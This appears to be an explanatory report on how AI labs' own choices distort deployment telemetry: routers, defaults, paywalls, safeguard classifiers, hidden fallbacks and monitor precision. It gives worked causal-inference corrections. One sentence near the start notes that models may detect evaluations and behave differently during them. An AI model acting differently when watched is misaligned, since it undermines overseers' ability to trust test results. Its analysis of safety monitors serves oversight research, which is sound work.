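# Correcting AI deployment data for the lab's own interventions

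## What deployment telemetry is and how a lab changes it

Deployment telemetry is the data that a company records about an AI system after releasing it. It covers how many people use the system and for what, how they rate its answers, which requests the automatic checks flag, what users complain about and which incidents become known. The companies that build large AI models, called "labs", judge the safety of a released system partly from this data. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires monitoring after release as part of risk analysis.

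But the lab that collects this data also runs the system. It chooses which model answers, what a subscription costs, what the safety checks block and where the complaint button sits. Each of these is an intervention, meaning a choice by the lab that changes what users get or what the lab records. If the lab records few harmful answers in a month, the model may have behaved well. Equally, a filter may have stopped the risky requests before the model could answer them, or most users may never have found the button.

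### What labs record and why they need it

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* sorts deployment information into data on where companies integrate a model and how much they use it, data on how people use particular applications (activity logs, user feedback, reports of flaws), and data on real-world harm. Companies collect the application data inconsistently and rarely to a common standard.

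Much of the recording is automatic. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring in layers. Fast classifiers, programs that sort text into acceptable and suspect, screen requests and answers as they pass. Slower, more thorough classifiers then check the conversations that the fast ones flagged. Offline monitors periodically search pooled logs for failures that the fast layer cannot catch. If the fast layer misses a conversation, the slower classifiers never receive it, and only the periodic review or a person will find it. The paper cites an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the cases.

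Tests before release cannot replace any of this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of why. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as AI 800-4, and it draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. Testers work in controlled settings, while real users bring situations the tests don't cover. The same model can also answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, so a model that passes a test can still fail in use. Researchers have also found models that can detect an evaluation and may therefore behave differently during one.

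The NIST report divides monitoring into six kinds: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, whether it resists attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society. Practitioners agree that they need all six but lack settled methods for them. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one workshop attendee said. Others complained that they had no reliable correct answers to grade against, that logs are scattered across many machines, and that firms underuse the telemetry they already have.

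The report lists feedback loops as a gap but does not fill it. Its discussion of them is mostly about how people and AI systems influence each other, and how findings from real use should improve the next round of tests. The lab's effect on its own data comes up most directly in an attendee's question about how a "tighter loop between monitoring and interventions" affects the monitoring of drift, which is gradual change in a system's inputs or performance. Rao and colleagues record the question but do not answer it.

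### One request, from plan to log entry

A woman who looks after her elderly father might ask a chat app how much of his heart medicine would be dangerous. Her question goes through eight stages before it becomes a record in the lab's database, and the lab can influence every stage.

The first intervention she meets is the paywall, a rule that reserves a model or feature for paying subscribers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes one such feature, a menu for choosing a model by hand. On the free plan, she may get a weaker model. The paywall also changes the record, though this is harder to notice. The stronger model's log now holds only subscribers' questions, and subscribers may include more programmers and fewer worried daughters like her.

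Within a plan, the default is the setting a user has until she changes it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026 list one version of GPT-6 for the higher plans and another for the free and cheapest ones. Users in a hurry keep the default, so a model's usage count partly reflects the lab's choice of default. Similarly, a risky feature that is off by default will produce few incidents because few people turn it on.

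Next, software called a router may decide which model answers the request. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that weighed the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and the user's explicit wishes. OpenAI also kept training it on signals such as users switching models. The router therefore determines which model answers the carer's question and which model's log records it, and that choice depends partly on how other users reacted to earlier answers.

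Then a safeguard classifier checks the request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes such classifiers as smaller automated AI systems that detect when someone asks the main model for help with a restricted task, or when its output is harmful. A question about dangerous doses can look like a plan to poison someone. If the classifier flags it, the lab can block the request or use a fallback, in which a different and usually less capable model answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the fallback is on by default in the company's apps and off by default for developers who connect their own software. Whether the lab blocks the request or switches models, the first model doesn't fully answer her, so her question adds little or nothing to that model's count of harmful answers, regardless of how the model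 would have behaved. The flag is also poor evidence about her, because Anthropic's checks cover memory, files and search results too, and text she never typed can set them off.

If the user receives an answer, the lab's standing instructions to the model help determine whether it names a dose or refers her to a pharmacist. The lab's definition of harm determines whether that answer counts as an incident. Labs often use another language model to grade answers, and these graders have biases. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that systematically favours long responses.

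After reading the answer, the user may rate it, rephrase her question, or close the app and ask elsewhere. If she leaves, the lab loses a conversation and receives no complaint. If the lab surveys users, it will mostly hear from dissatisfied ones, as an attendee at the NIST workshops warned. Whether she complains formally depends on how much effort it takes and whether she knows she can, both of which depend on the product's design.

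The last step is the log entry, where simple record-keeping can introduce errors. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn that statistics recorded under the requested model's name will be wrong whenever a fallback model answers. After a conversation has fallen back, later turns can go straight to the second model with no marker in the response text, so counting markers will undercount fallbacks. The detailed usage record for each turn has the correct figure.

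Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem with self-driving cars in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. Companies testing in California had to report their miles driven and their "disengagements", the moments when automated driving stopped and a human took over. The reports were accurate, but they couldn't be used to rank the companies, because each company chose its own vehicles and routes, and a low rate could reflect either a good system or easy roads.

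### The causal vocabulary

Confounding occurs when something affects both which option a request gets and how the request turns out. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a router that sends harder requests to the larger model. That model can then look worse in the log merely because its requests were harder. Suppose 2,000 requests come in, half of them hard, and the router sends most of the hard ones to the large model.

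| Harmful answers | Hard requests | Easy requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 27 of 900 (3%) | 1 of 100 (1%) | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) |
| Small model | 6 of 100 (6%) | 18 of 900 (2%) | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) |

The large model gives harmful answers half as often as the small one on both hard and easy requests, but it looks slightly worse in the last column.

A counterfactual is what would have happened if the lab had made a different choice. If the large model had answered all 2,000 requests at the rates in the table, it would have given 30 harmful answers to the hard requests and 10 to the easy ones, or 2% overall. The small model would have given 60 and 20, or 4%. In the usual notation, A is the model that answered, Y is the outcome (here 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise), and Y(a) is the outcome if model a had answered. The average in a raw log for requests that the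 large model received is E[Y | A = large], which is 2.8%. The safety question is about E[Y(large)], the average if the large model had answered every request, which is 2%.

If the lab randomised the choice of model by tossing a coin for each request, both models would get about 500 hard and 500 easy requests, and the plain averages would come out near 2% and 4% with no further correction. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study the case in which users pick the model for reasons that the log does not contain, such as when a reader who likes concise prose picks a terse model and then rates it generously. They conclude that in this case no log is large enough without some randomisation. The lab can do better when its own router chose the model, because it can store the information the router used and compare similar requests, as the table does. Frauen and colleagues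 say it is still an open question whether the stored prompt and context are enough for that.

Selection determines which cases enter the record. Suppose a system gives 100 harmful answers a month and users report ten of them. The lab then moves the report button into a submenu, and the next month users report four. Reported harm has fallen by 60%, but the system still gave 100 harmful answers.

Endogeneity, the broadest of these terms, means that the thing studied and the data about it have common causes or affect each other. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital program that predicts which patients will return within thirty days. Doctors who trust the program book follow-up appointments for patients at high risk. If it flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would return if nobody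 did anything, and the appointments keep 15 of those 40 at home, the hospital counts 25 returns. It concludes that the program has got worse, even though the program's warnings helped prevent the other 15 returns. In the paper's simulations, a monitor that ignored this effect was the quickest to detect some failures and among the slowest to detect others. A lab that runs a chat service makes a similar mistake if it tightens a filter after a bad month, sees the incident count drop, and relaxes the filter because the count is low.

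### Why more of the same data does not help

Ordinary noise is chance variation, and it shrinks as the sample grows. In the table, the gap of 0.4 percentage points between the two models has a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about 0.7 points, so a careful analyst would not conclude that the models differ. If each model had answered a million requests under the same routing, the gap would still be 0.4 points, but the standard error would be only about 0.02. The analyst would then be almost certain that the large model is more dangerous, when it is actually half as dangerous as the other. Frauen and colleagues make the same point about biased judges, where more graded examples make the estimate more precise without removing its bias.

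What users want can also drift without any action by the lab. When schools reopen and pupils arrive with homework questions, the share of harmful answers may fall because the mix of requests has changed. That fall is real, and a fresh sample will measure it correctly. But drift and intervention can look alike. If medical questions drop by a third in a week, people may have lost interest, or the lab may have widened a medical classifier that Monday and driven them away. The usage curve is the same either way, and a longer curve would not settle the cause, though a dated list of the lab's changes might.

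To correct the data, a lab, or an auditor with access, first traces each figure back to the product decisions behind it. It then defines exactly what it wants to measure, including which interventions it assumes are in force. It also needs data that ordinary logging doesn't supply: a random sample of conversations, graded for harm whether or not anyone complained, and a record of the options the system had for each request, with the probability of choosing each one (its propensity). The lab can then withhold an intervention from a randomly chosen group of users and compare them with the users who have it. If nobody randomised anything, an outage or a staggered launch may offer a partial substitute, and the lab can run logged conversations through another model to see how it would have answered. The final steps are to let outsiders check the figures and to decide how strong a safety claim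 the figures support.

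## Trace each figure back to the product decisions behind it

Most usage and incident figures are fractions, even when a company publishes only the numerator. The numerator counts the cases in which someone picks a model, sets off a filter or files a complaint. The denominator counts the users, sessions or requests in some period. Anyone tracing a figure should first write out the numerator, the denominator and the period, then list the interventions in force during that period that could have added cases to either count or kept them out. The list should give each intervention's start and end dates, the accounts it covered, and a judgement about whether the figure would have been higher or lower without it.

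How an intervention distorts a figure depends on the question the figure is meant to answer. Suppose a filter stops 90% of dangerous requests before they reach the model. The filter doesn't distort a count of the harmful answers the whole product gave, but that count is far too low if the question is how the model behaves when it receives such requests.

Finding the dates of product changes is often the slowest part. Companies announce launches in blog posts, new limits on help pages and corrections on social media, so an outsider has to compile them from all these sources, while an auditor inside the lab can ask for the change log.

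### A model that one user in a thousand chose

On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT in February. One reason it gave was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The denominator is all users, but the numerator could include only people who had GPT-4o in their menu, which excluded everyone on the free plan. OpenAI had removed the model when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after complaints from subscribers to Plus and Pro, two of its paid plans. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) says the model returned for "pro users".

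To correct for this, an analyst needs p, the share of the day's users who had access, which OpenAI's notice doesn't give. The share of people with access who chose GPT-4o is 0.1% divided by p. That is 0.5% if one user in five had access, 1% if one in ten did, and 2% if one in twenty did. Using the paying share of all accounts as p would probably make the correction too large, because subscribers are likely to open the app more often than free users and so make up a larger share of the day's users than of accounts.

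Two other choices push the figure down. GPT-4o was no longer the default, so its users had to select it. The figure also covers a single day, so it misses subscribers who used GPT-4o only on other days. If each of its users chose it one day a week, 0.7% of users would have chosen it over a week.

The 0.1% is still a good estimate of how many users would miss the model on an ordinary day, which a company planning to retire it has reason to ask. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people used ChatGPT by August 2026. If only half as many used it in January, 0.1% was still half a million people a day.

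The figure understates demand by an unknown factor. It is also nearly useless for measuring exposure to risk, because it counts people and not conversations. If GPT-4o's users each sent ten times as many messages as everyone else, they would have sent about 1% of all messages. They may also have been unusual in ways that matter for safety. Goldman reported that some people upset by the August removal had used older models as therapists, friends or romantic partners. A small group like this could account for a large part of the risk of unhealthy attachment.

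Once OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT, incidents involving the model drop to zero in ChatGPT's next set of figures. Its former users' conversations, with whatever risks they involve, then appear in a newer model's log. OpenAI left GPT-4o available to developers, so other companies' apps could keep using it without adding to ChatGPT's counts.

OpenAI gave a similar reason in May 2026 for retiring two more models, o3 and GPT-4.5. Its release notes, copied in *GPT-5.5 Instant Update; ChatGPT Canvas Discontinued; o3 and GPT 4.5 Retiring*, cite limited usage and add that the models were available only to paying users, through the settings.

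### What a router did to the use of reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. A few days after the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the share of users who used one each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The figure rose sevenfold in a week because the product changed, not because people's problems became harder. Before the launch, users had to find a reasoning model in a menu, and as Willison remarked, very few did. Afterwards, the router sent them to one. The old figure mostly reflects who understood the menu and the new one mostly reflects the router's settings, so neither measures how many people needed a reasoning model.

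Goldman reported that in the same few days OpenAI also fixed faults in the routing and raised its usage limits. The limits matter because a person counts as a user of reasoning models after a single routed message. If the router sends 2% of messages to a reasoning model, independently of each other, someone who sends ten messages in a day has an 18% chance of counting (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and someone who sends twenty has a 33% chance. So if higher limits let people send more messages, the figure rises even though the router treats each message as before.

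In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan, according to a release note dated 11 December and quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. These users could still choose a reasoning model manually. OpenAI cited feedback that they preferred the ordinary chat experience, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports a source's claim that slow answers had reduced the number of daily users. The article adds that reasoning models cost OpenAI more to run.

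In August 2026, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced more changes: a new default model for free users, unlimited text chats and a "Think" button for harder questions. The change log for this figure therefore has at least four entries for free users alone.

| Date | Change for free users | Likely effect on the share using a reasoning model each day |
|---|---|---|
| Early August 2025 | GPT-5 launches with a router | Sharply up |
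| A few days later | Higher usage limits, repairs to the routing | Up from the limits, unclear from the repairs |
| 11 December 2025 | Automatic switching ends | Down |
| 6 August 2026 | New default model, unlimited text chats, Think button | Unclear: the button makes reasoning easier to reach, but a better default may make it less necessary |

This series mostly reflects OpenAI's product decisions, so a single line plotted from it would be a poor measure of public demand for careful answers.

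The December change also affects safety figures. According to The Decoder, the router had been sending conversations with signs of psychological distress to models better suited to them, and this stopped for free users. OpenAI defended the change by saying that the new default, GPT-5.2 Instant, did better on safety benchmarks. That may well be true, but analysts can't confirm it by simply comparing usage logs from before and after the change. In November the reasoning models' log included distressed free users whom the router had sent there, but by January the only free users in it were those who had selected a reasoning model themselves. The rate of harmful answers in that log could fall just because it no longer included the hardest conversations.

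A model can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for the August update, explains that ordinary chat users got a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol while users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, stayed on the July version. A log that records only "GPT-5.6 Sol" therefore mixes data from both versions.

### Which model gets the blame after a fallback

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions had requests rerouted this way. It had deliberately made the classifiers cautious and expected them to flag some harmless requests.

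With fallbacks of this kind, a lab has to decide which model to credit with each response. The choice can change which model has the higher harm rate, which is the share of conversations with a harmful response. Suppose users start 150,000 conversations of one question each, asking for the new model in 100,000 and the old model in 50,000. A classifier diverts 2,000 of the questions meant for the new model.

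| Model requested | Model that answered | Conversations | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | New | 98,000 | 98 |
| New | Old | 2,000 | 40 |
| Old | Old | 50,000 | 50 |

Both models gave harmful answers to one ordinary question in a thousand. Their overall rates differ only because of the flagged questions, which only the old model answered. If the lab counts each response under the requested model, the new model looks worse, with 138 harmful responses in 100,000 conversations (0.14%) against 0.10% for the old one, even though the old model wrote 40 of those 138. If the lab counts each response under the model that answered, the old model looks worse, with 90 in 52,000 (0.17%) against 0.10% for the new one.

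Crediting the model that answered, as Bricken and colleagues advise, correctly identifies which model wrote the harmful text. But it doesn't show which model is safer, because nobody knows how the new model would have handled those 2,000 questions. The lab should keep the three rows separate. Outside testers face the same ambiguity. *Behold Mythos!* reports an index score for Fable 5 "with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8", so the score measures the two models together.

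Anthropic's 5% also counts sessions, and the share of requests could be very different. Suppose there are 1,000 sessions of 20 requests each, and 50 of the sessions, or 5%, contain a fallback. If the classifier flags one request in each of those 50, it flags 50 requests out of 20,000, or 0.25%. But Anthropic says that in its apps the model menu stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If the flag comes halfway through, Opus answers about ten requests in each affected session, or 2.5% of the total. If the 50 affected sessions are instead coding jobs of 100 requests each, flagged at the start, Opus answers 5,000 requests out of 24,000, or about 21%.

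Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and try again. A user with switching off may therefore send several flagged requests in pursuit of something that would produce a single fallback with switching on.

An average over all sessions also doesn't show which users the safeguard affects most. In August Anthropic acknowledged that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The fallback rate for virologists must have been close to 100%, and many of them presumably stopped asking. Each one who stopped lowered the overall rate, even though the classifier hadn't changed.

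#### The safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic at first hid one of the safeguards. According to WinBuzzer, this safeguard could degrade or alter an answer without telling the user. WinBuzzer describes the target as distillation, but in the post it quotes, Anthropic gives the target as "frontier LLM development", meaning building the most advanced language models. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers objected, Anthropic apologised, and in the week of 11 June it began sending these requests visibly to Opus 4.8.

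A visible fallback is at least labeled, but a hidden one produces a worse answer under Fable 5's name, so a low rating or a failed test looks like a weakness of the model. The safeguard affected only 0.03% of requests, but these probably came from a small group of people. Suppose researchers building AI systems sent 1,000 of every million requests, and all 300 affected requests were theirs. The safeguard would then have altered 30% of the answers given to the people most likely to publish evaluations.

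The correction creates an artificial jump in the data. The kinds of requests that seemed to get ordinary Fable 5 answers in early June were counted as fallbacks from mid-June. A chart of visible fallbacks would rise at that point even if users made the same requests and the classifier flagged the same ones.

#### Changes after launch

In its August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained the classifier. In the company's testing, biology fallbacks dropped by about 85%. That figure covers only biology, so if biology had caused half of all fallbacks, the total would drop by about 42.5%, and if it had caused a fifth, by about 17%.

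The update moved a large group of questions back into Fable 5's log, including many about symptoms and lab results. Fable 5 could give more harmful answers after August just because it was answering more medical questions, even if the model had not changed. Its harm rate could rise or fall, depending on whether those questions were riskier than its usual ones. Opus lost the same questions, so its figures shifted too. The date of the change also depends on the channel, since Anthropic changed the classifier in its own apps and developer platform on 6 August, and cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock were to follow. By then, biology requests were falling back to the newer Opus 5, while cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8.

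Access to the model also changed. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions until 22 June and then charge extra for it, which would leave a smaller and probably more professional group of users. It also suspended the model for a time, which by itself will lower any monthly incident count that spans the suspension. Flagged queries are still rerouted in a newer release, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the same routing in cybersecurity and biology.

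### When the flag follows the account

The fallbacks described so far depend on what a conversation contains. OpenAI's safeguards for Codex also depend on the user's history, so something the user did days earlier may cause a switch.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the system OpenAI introduced in February, which pairs a fast classifier for cybersecurity topics with a slower monitor that assesses the danger. OpenAI uses the results to route some high-risk traffic to a less capable model and to build a risk record for each account.

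OpenAI tested the slower monitor on deliberately difficult examples, including attacks that had fooled an earlier version. On user prompts, the monitor caught 77.8% of dangerous items (its recall), and 37.1% of its flags were correct (its precision). On the model's responses, recall was 88.8% and precision was 24.1%, so about three in four flagged responses did not belong in the dangerous categories. OpenAI accepted the low precision because it preferred false alarms to missed attacks.

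Given these two numbers, a count of flags is a poor measure of misuse. If the monitor flags 1,000 prompts at that precision, 371 are dangerous. Since it catches only 77.8% of dangerous prompts, the true number is 371 divided by 0.778, or about 477. The raw count is more than twice that, even though the monitor missed over a hundred dangerous prompts. This correction works only for traffic like the test set. Everyday traffic has easier cases but far fewer dangerous ones, so the monitor's precision there could be higher or lower, and a lab has to measure it.

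OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned on launch day that the monitors might affect legitimate developers during calibration, and they did. In the forum post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a subscriber noticed that the tool had become slower and turned on detailed logging. The log for 12 February showed that GPT-5.2 had answered. In another forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user complained of false cybersecurity flags, and a quoted message shows that OpenAI was still planning to add notices of rerouting. A bug reportedly caused some of the excess flags.

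Without these dates, someone reading that month's telemetry could mistake a jump in flagged accounts for a wave of attempted hacking. They could also miss that some complaints about GPT-5.3-Codex came from people who were using GPT-5.2 without knowing it.

By the middle of the year, OpenAI had a more open procedure for its newer models. A notice appears while an extra check runs, and the user may choose to retry with a faster, weaker model. After many risky-looking requests, the extra checks can apply to every request from the account, including those unrelated to security or biology. If a user gets tired of waiting and accepts the faster model, the log shows only that they chose it, which looks like a preference for speed to an analyst who doesn't know about the check.

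Silent switches still seem to occur, however. In an OpenAI forum thread from August 2026, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a subscriber posted network data with separate fields for the model requested, GPT-5.6 Pro, and the model the system selected, GPT-5.5 mini. Another user reported that the label on the message still named the better model. OpenAI replied in the thread that account activity may temporarily limit access to some models, even for paying users, and that it could not give details. A handful of posts can't establish how common this is. But the posted data included both model names, so the system already produces the record an auditor would need.

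Developers can face a harsher response. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that suspicious activity above a threshold can lead to a temporary loss of access. If a company labels each of its end users with an identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organisation. Suppose an app with 1,000 users has one suspicious user and no identifiers. Suspending the app removes the other 999 users from the following days' data along with the suspicious one. Incidents, usage and complaints all fall, but none of these changes reflects how the model behaves.

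### People and conversations missing from the data

Some conversations never enter a dataset, regardless of what the model did in them. OpenAI's Signals project, which publishes statistics on how people use ChatGPT, covers messages from Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts. These are mostly accounts that individuals manage themselves, so the data leave out organisations' accounts. In the method notes for an earlier release, OpenAI acknowledged that the statistics probably understate business use and reported limiting them to accounts with a declared age of at least 18. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) give the details of the method for the current release, *OpenAI Signals v3.0*, in a separate data dictionary, which is worth reading before using any of the percentages.

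The direction of this gap can change over time. When an employer buys ChatGPT for its staff, people who had used personal accounts for work move to company accounts and no longer appear in Signals, so work use appears to fall just as the employer adopts ChatGPT. OpenAI also found that people over 35 were sending a growing share of messages, but that analysis includes only users who reported their age. The dataset is restricted to declared adults, so it can't support any claim about children.

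A new feature also changes the shares of other uses. OpenAI reports that multimedia use reached 7.8% of messages after it released a new image tool in April 2026. If five of 100 messages are about health and a new image tool adds eight messages, health's share falls from 5% to 4.6%, even though people ask as many health questions as before.

Privacy settings remove other conversations. Individual users can keep their chats out of OpenAI's model training by opting out or using temporary chats, and OpenAI excludes data from business products by default. These rules cover training and don't by themselves exempt a conversation from safety checks, but a research team that samples from the training data will miss the excluded conversations. If someone who has opted out rates an answer, however, OpenAI may use the entire conversation for training. The only new conversations from opted-out users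 in such a sample would be ones they felt strongly enough to rate, which makes the bias of complaint data worse.

Zero data retention goes further: OpenAI does not keep an eligible business customer's prompts or responses after processing them, even in its abuse-monitoring logs. Automated checks still run, but only on one interaction at a time, so they might never flag a customer who spreads a dangerous project over fifty harmless-looking requests.

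In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a partial remedy called Private Safety Processing (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). The system looks for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's in encrypted form with keys that the customer controls. When it detects a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert but not the text. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI must report by law. The system does not cover consumer plans (The Next Web, *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*), but zero retention never applied to those.

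This may be enough for enforcement, but it makes harm hard to measure, because OpenAI staff can't read a flagged conversation to check whether the flag was right unless the customer chooses to share it. Suppose 200 alerts arrive in a month and the system's precision is somewhere between 25% and 90%. Between 50 and 180 of the alerts are then real cases, and the number of cases that triggered no alert is unknown.

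Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's rule for Fable 5. At launch, Anthropic said it would keep all traffic for 30 days, including business customers' data, and use it only for safety. The rule gives Anthropic text to examine for a limited time, but some customers with strict confidentiality duties will have stayed away because of it. Anthropic later announced an exemption for eligible businesses, so the date matters here too.

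If a coverage gap leaves out a share m of conversations, the overall harm rate is (1 − m)h + mg, where h is the harm rate in the remaining conversations and g is the rate in the missing ones. Suppose 30% of conversations are missing and h is 0.10%. The overall rate is 0.10% if the missing conversations have the same harm rate as the rest, 0.22% if their rate is five times as high, and 0.07% if they contain no harm. A lab that can't examine the missing conversations should at least publish m and limit its claim to the accounts it can see.

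### Records to ask for

An auditor can use the following table as a starting list, adding the date of each change and the accounts it covered.

| Intervention | Figure affected | Likely direction of bias | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paywall on a model | Share of all users who choose it | Too low as a measure of demand | Daily active users by plan, with the models open to each |
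| Default model | Each model's share of usage | Too high for the default as a measure of preference, too low for the rest | Default in force at each date, and whether the user changed it |
| Router | Share of users reaching a model, and its harm rate | Usage follows the router's settings; harm rate can move either way | Router version and decision for each request |
| Fallback credited to the requested model | Requested model's harm rate | Too high if the fallback model's answers are more harmful than its own, too low if less | Requested model and answering model for each response |
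| Hidden safeguard | Ratings and test scores | Too low as a measure of the model's ability | Internal marker on every altered response |
| Broad classifier | Count of harmful answers by the main model | Too low as a measure of how it would behave unprotected | Classifier version and verdict for each request |
| Account-level checks | Use of faster, weaker models | Too high as a measure of preference | Account's status at the time of each request |
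| Suspension of an account or organisation | Incidents, complaints and usage | Counts too low; rates can move either way | Dates of suspension and the traffic lost |
| Exclusion of business accounts | Share of use by purpose | Too low for work | Number of messages by account type, including excluded types |
| Zero data retention | Count of confirmed harms | Too low | Request and alert totals for these customers, plus any cases they agree to share |
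| Training opt-out with an exception for ratings | Ratings and harm rates in samples of training data | Tilted towards conversations that provoked a strong reaction | Reason each conversation entered the sample |

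## State the safety question as a causal quantity

An analyst with a dated record of every intervention can still compute the wrong quantity. "How harmful is it?" could refer to the product as it runs today, one model on its own, the difference a safeguard makes, or a product the lab hasn't launched. The analyst can use the same log to help answer all four questions, and the answers can differ several-fold.

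Statisticians call the exact quantity to be estimated the estimand, and clinical trials have well-developed rules for defining it. In its guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration ties the estimand to the clinical question and asks researchers to consider in advance events that complicate a trial, such as a patient stopping the drug or adding another. *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury et al., 2025) lists five components: the population, the treatments, the endpoint, the summary measure and the handling of those complicating events. For a chat service, these might be all conversations in a month, the routing rule, whether a response was harmful, the share of conversations with a harmful response, and a rule for users who switch models or leave halfway.

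### An invented service

A hypothetical chat service has two models, a default model A and a more careful model B. In one month it handles 100,000 sensitive conversations (about drug doses or self-harm, for example) and 900,000 ordinary ones. A router sends 90% of the sensitive conversations and 10% of the ordinary ones to B, and the rest to A, choosing at random within each group. A gives a harmful response in 4% of sensitive conversations and 0.1% of ordinary ones. For B the rates are 1% and 0.05%. We assume for now that the lab knows which responses were harmful.

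| Model that answered | Sensitive: harmful / total | Ordinary: harmful / total | All: harmful / total | Harm rate in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 / 10,000 | 810 / 810,000 | 1,210 / 820,000 | 0.148% |
| B | 900 / 90,000 | 45 / 90,000 | 945 / 180,000 | 0.525% |
| Both | 1,300 / 100,000 | 855 / 900,000 | 2,155 / 1,000,000 | 0.216% |

B is safer than A on both kinds of conversation, with a quarter of A's harm rate on sensitive ones and half on ordinary ones. But its overall harm rate in the log is about 3.6 times A's, because half of B's conversations are sensitive, compared with 1.2% of A's.

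Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and it occurs in real products. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) reports one in the advertising logs of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Users clicked the second ad on 7.5% of pages where Bing predicted many clicks on the top ad, and on 6.2% of other pages, so a popular top ad seemed to help the ad below it. But when the researchers split the pages by how many clicks Bing predicted for the second ad, users in both groups clicked that ad less often when the top ad was popular (4.8% against 5.1%, and 15.6% against 18.1%). The likely explanation is that people searching for something to buy click more on every ad. The researchers warned that a factor missing from their data could reverse the result again.

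### Four questions and their answers

As before, Y marks a harmful response, and Y(a) is what the outcome would have been if model a had answered. Since A is now the name of a model, M stands for the model that actually answered. S is the kind of conversation, R is the current router, and Y(R) is the outcome when R chooses the model.

| Question | Estimand | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the deployed service respond harmfully? | E[Y(R)] | 0.216% |
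| How often would it do so if one model answered everyone? | E[Y(A)] and E[Y(B)] | 0.49% and 0.145% |
| How much harm does the router prevent? | E[Y(A)] − E[Y(R)] | 0.27 percentage points |
| What will the harm rate be after a planned redesign? | E\*[Y(R\*)] | 0.28%, if the forecast is right |

The deployed rate is 2,155 harmful responses divided by a million conversations. It needs no causal correction, and it is the right figure for measuring how much harm users encountered last month.

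For a single model, the analyst takes its harm rate on each kind of conversation and weights it by that kind's share of all conversations:

E[Y(A)] = Σₛ P(S = s) × E[Y | M = A, S = s] = 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.49%

The same sum for B is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.05% = 0.145%. There would have been 4,900 harmful responses if A had answered everyone, and 1,450 if B had. A lab needs these figures if it plans to retire one of the models or sell one to developers who won't have the router.

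The log's figures of 0.148% and 0.525% use the same harm rates but weight them by the mix of conversations that each model happened to receive. They are E[Y | M = A] and E[Y | M = B]. They correctly describe the harm rate in each model's actual workload, which could help plan how many reviewers each model needs, but they don't show which model is safer.

The router prevented 2,745 harmful responses in a month (4,900 minus 2,155), compared with sending every conversation to A. If the lab had instead sent a random 18% of conversations to B, the same share the router sent, it would have had 4,279 harmful responses (82% of 4,900 plus 18% of 1,450). So having B answer some conversations accounts for 621 of the prevented responses, and choosing the right conversations for it accounts for the other 2,124. A lab that says its router prevents 56% of harmful responses should say what it is comparing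 the router with.

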